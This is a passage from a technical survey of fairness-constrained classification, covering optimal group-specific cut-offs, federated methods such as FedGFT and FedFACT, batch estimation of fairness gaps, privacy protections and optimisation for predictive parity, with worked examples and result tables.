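Zeng and colleagues also prove that the trade-off curve, which plots the lowest possible error against the permitted gap, is convex for every linear measure. In the first table, for example, each step adds more mistakes than the one before. The curve is convex because mixing two rules averages both their errors and their gaps. An equal mix of the rules for gaps of 0.20 and 0.10 gives a gap of 0.15 and 580 expected mistakes. The best rule for a gap of 0.15 can't do worse, and it makes 579.

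### Earlier steps

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, had already proved that group-specific cut-offs are optimal under exact statistical parity and under equal false positive rates. Under statistical parity, a court must detain the same share of each group, so it prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest people in each. Their theorem doesn't cover equal opportunity and gives no formula for the cut-offs.

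They also estimated how much worse the constrained rules perform, using data for 3,377 defendants from Broward County and having every rule detain 30% of them. A single cut-off would detain 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. The table compares three constrained rules with the single cut-off. "Low risk" defendants are those the single cut-off would have released.

| Constraint | Detainees who are low risk | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
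|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Statistical parity among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a single cut-off satisfies a different idea of equality, in which everyone faces the same standard. Using different cut-offs for different groups violates that equality, whatever the effect on accuracy. In the worked case, an applicant with η = 0.55 gets the job in group 1 but not in group 0.

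Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, also derived cut-offs, but they treated a fairness measure as a second prediction problem, in which the classifier's decisions should predict group membership poorly. The optimal rule compares η with a cut-off that can vary from person to person. The accuracy lost to fairness depends on how closely the probability of being qualified aligns with the probability of belonging to a group. In their version, the user chooses λ and sees the resulting gap only afterwards.

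Later papers explicitly linked the permitted gap to the cut-offs. *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (2021) derived the shift for statistical parity. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) treated several metrics together, and Zeng and colleagues' paper has since replaced that report.

### When the classifier may not use the group

An employer may have legal or ethical reasons not to use an applicant's group in the decision, even if the training data include it. The classifier then has only the features X. Zeng and colleagues show that the gaps in selection rates and true positive rates are still linear, but the weights now depend on q, the probability that someone with these features belongs to group 1. For statistical parity, the rule compares P(Y=1 | X) with the cut-off

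1/2 + λ(q − P(A=1)) / (2·P(A=1)·P(A=0)).

With groups of equal size and λ = −0.1, the cut-off is 0.42 for someone with q = 0.9, 0.50 for someone with q = 0.5, and 0.58 for someone with q = 0.1. An applicant from group 0 whose features are typical of group 1 also gets the lower cut-off. The best rule that doesn't use the group can't be more accurate than the best rule that does, because a classifier with access to the group could ignore it.

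### When many people share a score

If the features have only a few possible values, many people can have exactly the same η, and moving a cut-off past that value makes the selection rate jump. This happens in the earlier example with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, where a cut-off of 0.5 gives true positive rates of 48/52 = 0.92 in group 0 and 39/43 = 0.91 in group 1. To close this small gap with the least loss of accuracy, the cut-off for group 0 has to be exactly 0.6, a score that 20 people share. Rejecting all of them would lower the group's true positive rate to 0.69.

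Zeng and colleagues prove that in such cases an optimal rule keeps the same cut-offs but randomises the decision for people exactly on them. Here it selects each of the 20 with probability 0.93, which makes the true positive rates equal and adds only about 0.3 expected mistakes.

Equalized odds can require random decisions even without ties. Suppose η is almost always near 0 or 1 in one group and is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the other. Deliberately making some random mistakes in the first group can make both of its error rates match the second group's. Cut-offs alone could do this only by selecting very few people or nearly everyone. Zeng and colleagues' formula for equalized odds, which has one cut-off per group, does not allow for this case.

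### Three methods built on the formula

In practice nobody knows η, so Zeng and colleagues turn the formula into three methods that learn from data, intervening before, during and after training. The cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.4 from the worked case illustrate each method.

The first method resamples the training data so that an ordinary classifier, with its usual cut-off of 1/2, reproduces the fair rule. If a group's cut-off should be c, the method multiplies its number of qualified people by 1 − c and its number of unqualified people by c, then rescales. Group 0, whose cut-off should be 0.6, has 600 qualified and 400 unqualified people, which become 600 × 0.4 = 240 and 400 × 0.6 = 240. Someone who had η = 0.6 is equally likely to be qualified or unqualified in the new data, which puts them on the ordinary cut-off. Group 1 also ends up with equal numbers.

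The second method leaves the data unchanged and adjusts the loss for each type of mistake. In group 0, the loss is 0.6 for selecting an unqualified person and 0.4 for rejecting a qualified one. Selecting someone therefore has the lower expected loss when 0.6(1 − η) < 0.4η, that is, when η > 0.6. In group 1, the two losses are swapped.

The third method, the plug-in rule, trains an ordinary model to estimate η in each group, puts the estimates into the formula, and searches for the λ that gives the required gap. If the limit changes later, only the search has to be repeated. The other two methods need new training for every λ they try, though Zeng and colleagues save time by adjusting λ 15 times while a neural network trains.

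They first tested the methods on synthetic data for which they could calculate the best possible classifier. With 10,000 training examples and logistic regression, all three methods came within about half a percentage point of its accuracy. For equal opportunity, the best possible accuracy was 75.7% with a permitted gap of 0.30, 75.3% with 0.20, 74.5% with 0.10 and 73.1% with no gap permitted, so each reduction in the gap lowered accuracy by more than the last.

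They then trained small neural networks on three real datasets, with 50 random splits of each into training and test data. The table shows the average gap in selection rates on the test data for several targets.

| Dataset | Target gap | Resampling | Group-wise costs | Plug-in rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0 | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.006 |
| Adult | 0.08 | 0.075 | 0.079 | 0.082 |
| COMPAS | 0 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.030 |
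| COMPAS | 0.06 | 0.056 | 0.087 | 0.062 |
| COMPAS | 0.12 | 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Law school | 0 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.004 |

On average, the methods mostly came close to the target. The main exception was group-wise costs on COMPAS. Single runs were less reliable. On COMPAS, with a target of 0.12, the standard deviation between runs was about 0.04 for all three methods, so one trained classifier could easily miss the target by several percentage points.

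Zeng and colleagues also compared the methods with six others, two for each stage of intervention. Resampling traded off accuracy and fairness better than both alternatives, one of which never brought the gap close to zero. Group-wise costs did better than the two other training methods on COMPAS and about as well on the other datasets. The three methods that adjust a finished model performed about equally, which makes sense because all three estimate the same optimal classifier.

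### Extensions and later work

In *Fairness-aware Bayes optimal functional classification*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) extended the result to features that are whole curves, such as a measurement recorded continuously over time. Because η is usually too hard to calculate for such data, they use a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely a curve is among a group's qualified members than among its unqualified ones. Without a constraint, the cut-off for this ratio is P(A=a, Y=0)/P(A=a, Y=1). Equal opportunity changes only the denominator, subtracting λ in group 1 and adding it in group 0. With the numbers from the worked case, the cut-off in group 0 rises from 0.20/0.30 = 0.67 to 0.20/0.234 = 0.86, equivalent to the same cut-off of 0.56 for η. For curves that follow a Gaussian process, a standard model of random curves, they also provide an algorithm, with bounds on its gap and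 its loss of accuracy when it learns from a finite sample.

*Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) studies how quickly any method could learn the rule for statistical parity as the sample grows. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) works out the form of the optimal rule for more than two classes.

The plug-in rule is optimal only if the estimates of η are right. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, note that methods that adjust a finished model often lose more accuracy than methods that include fairness in training, but take much less computation to readjust when the limit on the gap changes. They try to get both advantages by training the model's internal features to suit later adjustment. Their analysis suggests that the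 trade-off is better when people's features lie close to the boundary of the fairest classifier, so they penalise distance from it during training. On real datasets, this consistently beat the ordinary plug-in rule and was competitive with methods that need retraining for each new limit.

The formula can also serve as a benchmark for other methods. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate the whole trade-off curve using only each person's group and η. They show that λ needs to be searched only over a limited range. For statistical parity, the absolute value of λ never has to exceed the larger group's share of the population, because at that value the cut-offs have reached 0 or 1 in both groups.

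The experiments used synthetic data, images with labels from many annotators, and the Adult data. The estimate had lower error at a given gap than three other approaches: Agarwal and colleagues' reduction, training with a smooth fairness penalty, and adjusting the cut-offs of a finished model. Only one method sometimes appeared to do better, but it optimises a different lower bound, which may be impossible for any classifier to reach. The values of η for the Adult data came from a logistic regression, so that curve is only as reliable as the regression's probabilities.

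## Computing the metric when the data are split between clients or batches

The methods so far assume that one computer can read all the training data. In federated learning, several clients, such as hospitals, banks or phones, train a model together without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to the clients. Each client trains it further on its own data and returns the new parameters, which the server combines into the next model. The standard method, FedAvg, averages the parameters, giving more weight to clients with more data.

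The server therefore has to reduce a gap between groups without seeing anyone's group, label or features. Making each client's own model fair, which Wang and colleagues call locally fair training, does not guarantee that the average of those models will be fair. They illustrate this with a college in which each department is a client.

| Department | Women: applied (accepted) | Men: applied (accepted) | Acceptance rates |
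|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 (18) | 10 (2) | 20% and 20% |
| B | 10 (8) | 90 (72) | 80% and 80% |
| Both | 100 (26) | 100 (74) | 26% and 74% |

Each department accepts women and men at the same rate, but the overall gap in acceptance rates is 0.48 because most women applied to the department that rejects most people. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data does not hold in the data as a whole.

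### Local and global fairness

*FairFed* (2021) distinguishes global fairness, measured on all clients' data combined, from local fairness, measured on one client's data. Decisions can be globally fair without being locally fair. In *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, Hamman and Dutta (2023) describe two clients with the same mix of men and women, one of which lends only to men and the other only to women. If the clients are equally large, the global gap is 0 although both local gaps are 1.

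Wang and colleagues prove that neither local nor global fairness implies the other for any group-based metric, including predictive parity. The global gap can be arbitrarily close to 1 when every local gap is zero, and it can be zero when every local gap is 1, so no fixed weighted sum of the local gaps equals the global gap.

Hamman and Dutta measure unfairness using mutual information, which is how much the prediction reveals about a person's group, and split it into three parts. Unique disparity counts towards both the global and the local measure. Redundant disparity is only global, and arises when someone's client reveals something about their group. Masked disparity is only local, because it cancels out between clients. In the college, all of the disparity is redundant, so local correction would not remove it.

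Global and local fairness can both matter at once. *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital network that has a legal duty to be fair to everyone it serves, while each hospital also has to be fair to its own patients.

### How different the clients are

If all clients have the same mix of people, local fairness does lead to global fairness. Wang and colleagues measure departures from this ideal with a heterogeneity coefficient,

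β = the largest value, over all clients k, of |(d/b) × (b_k/d_k) − 1|.

Here b_k and d_k are the metric's denominators for groups 0 and 1 at client k, and b and d are the corresponding denominators for all the data. For statistical parity with women as group 0 and men as group 1, b_k/d_k is the number of women per man at client k. By the theorem, if no local gap exceeds α, the global gap is at most α + β.

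Department A has nine women per man, compared with one in the college as a whole, so β is 8. The bound is then 0 + 8, which is useless because no gap can exceed 1.

Comparing how the two groups are distributed gives a sharper limit. In the college, 90% of women and 10% of men applied to department A, so 80% of the women would have to switch departments to match the men's distribution. The global gap is at most α plus this share. Replacing the women's acceptance rate in each department with the men's changes the women's overall rate by at most α. Any remaining gap is due only to the groups applying to different departments, and it is at most the share that would have to switch times the difference between the highest and lowest departmental rates. In the college this product is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which equals the gap.

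The table compares the two measures for a college with two equally large departments and as many women as men.

| Women among applicants to A and B | β | Share of women who would have to move |
|---|---|---|
| 51% and 49% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 55% and 45% | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 90% and 10% | 8 | 0.80 |

The last column also gives the largest global gap possible when both local gaps are zero. The gap is that large only if one department accepts everybody and the other accepts nobody.

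A related theorem in the preprint is too strong. According to it, if a model's global gap stays zero however the clients are weighted, all clients must have the same rates. But suppose equal numbers of men and women apply to each department, and A accepts 20% of each group while B accepts 80%. The overall rates for women and men are then equal under any weighting, although the departments' rates differ. The weaker conclusion, that every local gap must be zero, is correct.

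### Adding up the global gap

For a proper metric, the server can calculate the global gap from numbers that the clients supply. If the clients are departments, for example, the women's overall acceptance rate is the number of women accepted across all departments divided by the total number of women who applied. That total is fixed, so each department can divide the number of women it accepted by the total, and the results add up to the overall rate.

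In Wang and colleagues' notation, client k has a share w_k of the data and calculates

F_k = a_k/b − c_k/d,

where a_k and c_k are its own numerators but b and d are the denominators for all the data. The signed global gap is then the sum of w_k × F_k. In department A, accepted women are 0.18 of the applicants and accepted men 0.02. Women and men each make up half of the college's applicants, so F is 0.18/0.5 − 0.02/0.5 = 0.32. In department B it is 0.08/0.5 − 0.72/0.5 = −1.28. Each department has half of the data, so the global gap is (0.32 − 1.28)/2 = −0.48, negative because women have the lower rate. The values of F are not the local gaps, which are both zero.

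Since b and d don't depend on the model's parameters, the gradient of the global gap is also the weighted sum of the gradients of the F_k. Each client can calculate its part from its own data, just as it does for the loss.

The training method FedGFT applies this result. It minimises the average loss plus λ times a penalty, which is either the absolute global gap or its square. Once the server knows b and d, each round of FedGFT has four steps:

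1. The server sends out the current model, and each client returns its value of F_k.
2. The server adds up the weighted values and sends back one number, C. For the absolute gap, C is 1 or −1, depending on the sign of the gap. For the squared gap, it is twice the signed gap.
3. Each client trains the model on its own loss plus λ × C × F_k.
4. The server combines the models, by averaging or any other standard method.

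In the college, C would be −1 for the absolute gap, so training would reward both departments for accepting women and rejecting men. The model could favour women within each department. It could also become more lenient in department A and stricter in B, which would close the overall gap without creating one within either department.

The method also works if some clients have data on only men or only women. Such a client has no local gap, because one of the two rates does not exist, but F_k is still defined. Like other gradient methods, it uses scores instead of yes/no decisions during training.

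Wang and colleagues prove that FedGFT approaches a stationary point, where the slope of the objective is zero, but this may not be the best model. The proof assumes that each client takes one gradient step per round, whereas clients took several in the experiments.

### Experiments with FedGFT

The experiments used three datasets: Adult (48,842 people, grouped as white or non-white), COMPAS (6,172 defendants, grouped as men or women) and CelebA (202,599 photographs of faces, also grouped as men or women, where the task was to predict whether the person is smiling). Each CelebA run drew 10,000 training and 6,000 test images. Ten clients trained for 20 rounds, using logistic regression for Adult and COMPAS and a neural network for CelebA. Wang and colleagues varied how much the clients differed in their mix of groups and labels, and ran each setting 20 times.

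The FedGFT paper compares its method with FedAvg and two methods designed to reduce unfairness. In local reweighting, each client adjusts the weights of its training examples. FairFed also corrects the models locally, then gives more weight to clients whose local gap is close to the global one. The table shows average results for the most heterogeneous clients, in per cent or percentage points.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates | Gap in true positive rates |
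|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | FedAvg | 79.8 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Adult | Local reweighting | 79.2 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Adult | FairFed | 67.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Adult | FedGFT | 80.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| COMPAS | FedAvg | 57.4 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| COMPAS | Local reweighting | 57.4 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| COMPAS | FairFed | 57.4 | 3.5 | 9.0 |
| COMPAS | FedGFT | 56.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| CelebA | FedAvg | 91.4 | 14.7 | 7.5 |
| CelebA | Local reweighting | 91.9 | 13.7 | 1.3 |
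| CelebA | FairFed | 91.7 | 13.8 | 7.7 |
| CelebA | FedGFT | 88.9 | 8.1 | 1.7 |

FedGFT had the smallest gaps on Adult and COMPAS. The COMPAS result is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 55% of the defendants did not reoffend. A model that predicted no reoffending for any defendant would be right almost as often as these models, and it would have no gap.

On CelebA, FedGFT cut the gap in selection rates from 14.7 to 8.1 points, but accuracy fell from 91.4% to 88.9%. Wang and colleagues call this loss negligible because it is within two standard errors, though the standard error was 3.6 points, so a loss of 7 points would also have counted as negligible. When the clients differed less, the loss was smaller but clearer relative to the standard errors. At the middle setting, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.7%, with standard errors of 0.3 and 0.5, while the gap fell from 13.6 to 4.9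 points. Local reweighting had a slightly smaller gap in true positive rates than FedGFT on CelebA at every setting, and higher accuracy, so correcting each client separately can be enough.

In further tests on COMPAS, results differed little between one, two and five passes through the local data per round, or between 5, 10 and 20 clients. The absolute and squared penalties gave similar results, but training was more stable with the squared penalty, where C shrinks as the gap closes instead of jumping between 1 and −1.

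In another test, every client had members of only one group. FedGFT still reduced the gaps, but with a greater loss of accuracy. With λ = 20, the gap in selection rates was 1.8 points and accuracy was 61.1%. When clients had members of both groups, the gap had been 0.35 points and accuracy 65.0%.

### Predictive parity with split data

Wang and colleagues developed this theory for proper metrics and left calibration for future work, but several of their results also apply to predictive parity.

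The bound α + β holds for predictive parity if β is calculated from the people whom the trained model selects. The proof relies on the global numerators and denominators being weighted sums of the clients' values, and on no group's rate exceeding 1. Predictive parity meets both conditions, and the proof does not require fixed denominators.

For predictive parity, β changes with the model. In the college, department A accepts nine women per man, while the college as a whole accepts 26 women for every 74 men, which makes β about 24.6. If both departments accepted half of their female and half of their male applicants, β would fall to 8 with the same applicants. Clients therefore have to train a model before they can calculate β for predictive parity, whereas for a proper metric they can calculate it before training and decide whether local correction is likely to suffice.

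The server can also calculate the global positive predictive values exactly. The two employers in an earlier example had values of 320/400 and 20/100. Each sends its two counts, and the server adds the numerators and denominators separately to get 340/500 = 0.68.

The gradient takes a little more work. Let A be the total number of qualified people selected from a group and B the total number selected, so that the positive predictive value is r = A/B. By the quotient rule,

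gradient of r = (gradient of A − r × gradient of B) / B.

A and B are sums over clients, and so are their gradients. If the server sends r and B back to the clients, each can calculate its own share of the expression. In the example, r is 0.68 and B is 500. Selecting one more qualified person raises r by about (1 − 0.68)/500 = 0.00064, and selecting one more unqualified person lowers it by about 0.68/500 = 0.00136. Each employer can calculate these changes without knowing anything else about the other employer's applicants. The server sends two numbers per group in addition to C, so the extra communication is trivial.

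With one gradient step per round, a version of FedGFT for predictive parity would therefore follow the exact gradient of its penalised objective. The constraint would still lack the convexity that statistical parity has, but splitting the data would not make that problem worse.

The difference appears when clients take several steps before reporting back. Suppose a classifier selects 400 people from a group, 320 of them qualified, and local training reduces this to 300 people, 270 of them qualified. With the old values r = 0.80 and B = 400, the formula gives a positive predictive value of 0.80 + (−50 + 0.80 × 100)/400 = 0.875, but the true value is 0.90. For the selection rate in a group of 1,000 people, the corresponding formula is exact for changes of any size, and here it gives a fall of 100/1,000.

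FedGFT is also inexact over several local steps, because the constant C goes out of date as soon as the gap changes, and averaging models trained separately for several steps differs from training one model on the combined data. But with fixed denominators, F_k remains correct throughout local training, whereas predictive parity adds two more quantities per group that go out of date.

### Estimating a gap from a batch

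A similar problem arises on a single computer. Large models are trained on small random batches of examples because processing all the data at every step would be too slow. This works for ordinary losses because the average loss in a batch and its gradient are unbiased estimates of their values on the full data, so their errors cancel out over many batches.

With fixed denominators, the signed gap is an average of the classifier's outputs with fixed weights (2 and −2 for statistical parity with equally large groups), so even a batch of one person gives an unbiased estimate of it.

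The average of a ratio over random batches generally differs from the ratio on the full data. Suppose half of a group is qualified and the model selects qualified people with probability 0.9 and unqualified people with probability 0.3. The positive predictive value is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. The natural batch estimate is the sum of the qualified people's selection probabilities divided by the sum of everyone's in the batch. The table shows the average of this estimate over random batches.

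| Batch size | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.625 |
| 10 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.748 |

With one person per batch, the selection probability cancels, so the estimated share of selected people who are qualified is 1 if that person is qualified and 0 if not. This estimate averages to the base rate, and its gradient is zero whatever the model predicts, so it can't guide training towards predictive parity. For larger batches, the bias is roughly inversely proportional to the batch size. If the model makes yes/no decisions, the share of qualified people among those selected is correct on average across batches where someone is selected, but the counts have no useful gradient.

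Taking the absolute value biases the estimate even for proper metrics, because positive and negative errors no longer cancel. For example, if statistical parity is computed on batches of one person and the model selects everyone with probability 0.5, the signed estimates are 1 and −1. These average to the true gap of 0, but their absolute values average 1. The absolute estimate is always twice the person's probability of selection, so penalising it only pushes selection probabilities down in both groups.

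Squaring the gap does not fix this, because the average of the squares includes the random variation between batches. One remedy is to estimate the gap from two independent batches and multiply the two estimates. *Metrizing Fairness* (2022) instead compares the groups' whole score distributions, and argues that some distances between them are easier to optimise than the usual one, the largest difference between the cumulative distributions. The square of one such distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, is an average over pairs of people, so random pairs give an unbiased estimate of it.

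In *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021) use a penalty that is zero exactly when statistical parity holds. For each combination of prediction and group, they square the share of people in that combination and divide the result by the share with that prediction times the share in that group. The penalty is the sum of these terms minus 1, which is about 0.026 for the hiring classifier. Unlike the statistical parity gap, this penalty has a denominator that changes with the classifier, because it includes the share of people with a given prediction.

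Their solution is to replace each fraction with a maximum. For any positive y,

x²/y = the maximum over u of 2ux − u²y,

and the maximum is at u = x/y. For a fixed u, the right-hand side is linear in x and y, so batch averages estimate it without bias. Training then adjusts the model to lower the objective and the values of u to raise it. Lowy and colleagues prove that this converges to an approximate solution with batches of any size, even one, and they adapt the method to equal opportunity and equalized odds. In their experiments it achieved the best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, with the largest advantage for small batches and many groups. No single approach has become standard, however. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* found three recent algorithms for constrained training that nobody had yet implemented,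 and compared them on US census data.

### Limiting global and local gaps together

FedGFT controls only the global gap, while Duan and colleagues limit both the global and local gaps by adjusting a trained model. The clients train the model with FedAvg, then each sends the server its counts of people by group, true label and whether the prediction was correct. The server solves a linear program to find the true positive rates that lose the least accuracy. To reach these rates, each client keeps the model's prediction with some probability and otherwise assigns a fixed class.

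The table shows results for three datasets, each with a different fairness metric. In Public Coverage, the task is to predict whether people have public health insurance, and the clients are the 50 US states. The third dataset has skin images with four possible diagnoses, split between five clients by patient age. The local gap is an average over clients.

| Dataset and metric | Limits on | Accuracy | Global gap | Local gap |
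|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, statistical parity | Nothing | 84.5% | 0.226 | 0.287 |
| Adult, statistical parity | Both gaps | 81.0% | 0.003 | 0.039 |
| Public Coverage, equal opportunity | Nothing | 77.8% | 0.062 | 0.103 |
| Public Coverage, equal opportunity | Global gap | 76.6% | 0.001 | 0.163 |
| Public Coverage, equal opportunity | Both gaps | 76.4% | 0.001 | 0.041 |
| Skin images, equalized odds | Nothing | 75.4% | 0.198 | 0.421 |
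| Skin images, equalized odds | Global gap | 74.9% | 0.048 | 0.241 |
| Skin images, equalized odds | Both gaps | 69.4% | 0.056 | 0.113 |

On Public Coverage, removing the global gap made the average local gap worse. On the skin images, most of the accuracy loss came from the local limits.

Duan and colleagues also varied the share of women at each client in the skin data. When every client had 40% women and the local gaps were already at most 0.05, tightening the global limit from 0.30 to 0.05 had no effect on accuracy. When the shares ranged from 10% to 90%, the same change reduced accuracy by 2.5% of its initial value. This fits the theory above, in which similar clients that are already locally fair can achieve global fairness with little further loss of accuracy.

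*FedFACT* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) also limits both gaps. It writes every constraint as a weighted sum of the clients' tables of outcomes, with weights that depend only on how many people each client has in each group and class. The method handles statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, all of which are proper. "Calibration" in its full name means adjustment, not the fairness metric. One version works during training and resembles the game of Agarwal and colleagues. The server keeps the penalties for the global limits, each client keeps the penalties for its own local limits, and the penalties determine how heavily each kind of mistake counts. The other version takes a trained model and searches for the penalties that turn its estimated probabilities into fair decisions.

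The table compares both versions with FedAvg and with Duan and colleagues' method on statistical parity, with FedFACT's limits set to 0.01. ENEM contains Brazilian school exam results. Each cell gives the accuracy, the global gap and the largest local gap, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | FedAvg | Duan and colleagues | FedFACT, during training | FedFACT, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
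| COMPAS | 69.7%, 0.277, 0.359 | 64.5%, 0.059, 0.094 | 61.2%, 0.041, 0.073 | 67.3%, 0.014, 0.064 |
| Adult | 84.5%, 0.177, 0.231 | 81.1%, 0.026, 0.059 | 82.0%, 0.001, 0.040 | 82.7%, 0.013, 0.027 |
| CelebA | 89.1%, 0.144, 0.131 | 85.6%, 0.031, 0.058 | 86.2%, 0.038, 0.047 | 87.1%, 0.009, 0.017 |
| ENEM | 72.5%, 0.216, 0.219 | 69.0%, 0.047, 0.069 | 68.3%, 0.049, 0.049 | 71.2%, 0.006, 0.020 |

Adjusting the finished model gave the highest accuracy of the three fair methods on every dataset. One reason is that this version is allowed to use each person's group in the decision, while the version that works during training is not. It may have been more accurate than Duan and colleagues' method because FedFACT mainly changes decisions about people close to a cut-off, whereas their random reassignment also changes decisions about people whose labels are nearly certain.

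Many of the gaps exceed the limit of 0.01. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the finite training data, since a model can meet a limit on its training examples and miss it on new ones. Local limits are especially prone to this because each client has only part of the data. The comparison did not include FedGFT.

Another successor, *Group Fair Federated Learning via Stochastic Kernel Regularization* (Arif et al., 2025), covers regression as well as classification. A variant delays some updates to reduce the number of communication rounds.

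### Keeping the counts private

Even when the data stay with the clients, the numbers they send can reveal something about individuals. For example, if a client has only one person's data, its value of F_k can reveal that person's group. *Privacy-Preserving Group Fairness in Cross-Device Federated Learning* (Pentyala, Neophytou and colleagues, 2025) combines two protections so that devices never have to disclose anyone's group. One is secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a result without seeing each other's inputs. It suits the methods above because the server needs only totals. The same is true for predictive parity, because the server can calculate its ratios from the total counts.

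The second protection is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that changing one person's record has little effect on the probability of any output. The parameter ε limits this effect, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. Duan and colleagues added noise to the counts for the Adult data. As ε fell from 1 to 0.05, the global gap rose from 0.017 to 0.072 and the local gap from 0.024 to 0.076, while accuracy stayed between 81% and 82%. The noise affected fairness more than accuracy, but both gaps were still far below those of FedAvg.

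Xue and Yu (2026), in *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy*, build on the group-wise cut-offs of Zeng and colleagues for statistical parity. To find the right λ, the server must estimate the gap at many possible values. Each client arranges its counts in a binary tree, in which every interval of possible values splits into two halves at the next level. One person's record affects only one interval per level, and the number of levels grows slowly as the search becomes finer, so the tree needs much less noise than a separate count for each value would. Because noise can make the estimated gap rise where the true gap can only fall, a further step restores the correct order.

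Their analysis separates the additional errors into four parts, according to what causes them: learning from finite data, making the learning private, imposing fairness without privacy, and making the fairness adjustment private. It assumes that the people at every client come from the same distribution, which excludes cases like the college, where women and men apply to different departments.

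## Optimising for predictive parity, which is not proper

Splitting the data across computers makes predictive parity only slightly harder to optimise for. The main obstacle, which exists even when one computer holds all the data, is that the classifiers that satisfy predictive parity do not always form a convex set. The standard solution is to fix the positive predictive value in advance. This makes the constraint linear, so one can solve the problem for many values and keep the best result.

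### Fixing the target

Suppose the employer wants a positive predictive value of at least t in group a. The expected number of qualified people selected must then be at least t times the expected number selected. With η for a person's probability of being qualified and f for the probability that the classifier selects them, this means

E[η·f | A=a] ≥ t · E[f | A=a].

Moving everything to the left gives

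E[(η − t)·f | A=a] ≥ 0.

The weights η − t do not depend on the classifier, so the constraint is linear.

With t = 0.75, each qualified person selected adds 0.25 to the group's total and each unqualified person selected subtracts 0.75. For the hiring classifier, the total in group 0 is 320 × 0.25 − 80 × 0.75 = 20, so group 0 meets the target. The total in group 1 is 150 × 0.25 − 100 × 0.75 = −37.5, so group 1 misses it.

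A classifier that selects nobody has a total of zero, so it satisfies the constraint even though its positive predictive value is undefined. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) avoids this by also requiring each group's selection rate to exceed a small constant, which is another linear constraint.

Two groups can both be above a floor and still have different values, so parity also needs a ceiling. The ceiling constraint reverses the inequality and is also linear. This leaves only t to find.

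The earlier worked case illustrates the search. It has 1,000 applicants in each group, with η spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 in group 0 and from 0 to 0.8 in group 1. With both cut-offs at 0.5, the positive predictive values are 0.75 and 0.65, and the employer can expect 575 mistakes. A group's positive predictive value is halfway between its cut-off and the top of its range, so each target value determines one cut-off for each group.

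| Target | Cut-off, group 0 | Cut-off, group 1 | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 700 |
| 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 625 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 600 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 625 |

The best target is 0.70. The employer then selects 750 people from group 0 and 250 from group 1, compared with 625 and 375 under no constraint. Predictive parity therefore doubles the gap in selection rates from 0.25 to 0.50. Statistical parity also led to 600 mistakes in this case, but with the cut-offs reversed, at 0.60 for group 0 and 0.40 for group 1.

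### Searching over intervals

Celis and colleagues turned this search into an algorithm with a guarantee, which they believe was the first for predictive parity. They require the lowest group's rate to be at least τ times the highest group's rate, where τ might be 0.8. The user also chooses a tolerance ε. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Divide the possible rates into τ/ε overlapping intervals, rounding the number up. Interval i runs from (i − 1)ε to iε/τ.
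2. For each interval, find the most accurate classifier whose rates in all groups lie inside it. The ends of the interval are constants, so this is a linear problem.
3. Of these classifiers, keep the one with the lowest error.

With τ = 0.8 and ε = 0.01, there are 80 linear problems. Interval 61, for example, runs from 0.60 to 0.7625, and the last runs from 0.79 to 1.

Suppose, for example, that the best fair classifier has rates of 0.605 and 0.75. Both lie in interval 61, so the algorithm's solution for that interval is at least as accurate. Any classifier in the interval also nearly satisfies the rule, because its lowest rate is at least 0.60 and 0.8 times its highest rate is at most 0.61. The final classifier is therefore at least as accurate as the best fair one and misses the ratio requirement by at most ε. If the solver for the linear problems is only approximate, with an error rate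 up to β times the minimum, the final classifier's error rate is at most β times that of the best fair one.

The algorithm handles a limit on the difference between rates in the same way. For a limit of 0.05 with ε = 0.01, it uses 95 intervals, each 0.06 wide. Every additional metric multiplies the number of problems, so two metrics at this tolerance need around 10,000 problems.

In practice the algorithm has to estimate the data distribution, which adds two errors. The error rate can rise by up to twice the total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions, a measure of how much probability the estimate puts in the wrong place. The fairness violation can rise by κ, which is twice the largest error in any group's rate for any possible classifier. (The comparison is now with the best classifier that meets a requirement stricter by κ.)

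The guarantee is weaker for predictive parity than for statistical parity because κ covers every classifier, including one that selects only a single rare type of applicant. That classifier's positive predictive value is the type's η, so a bad estimate for that type makes κ large, however rare the type is. By contrast, an estimated selection rate can be far off only if the estimate is wrong about a substantial share of the group.

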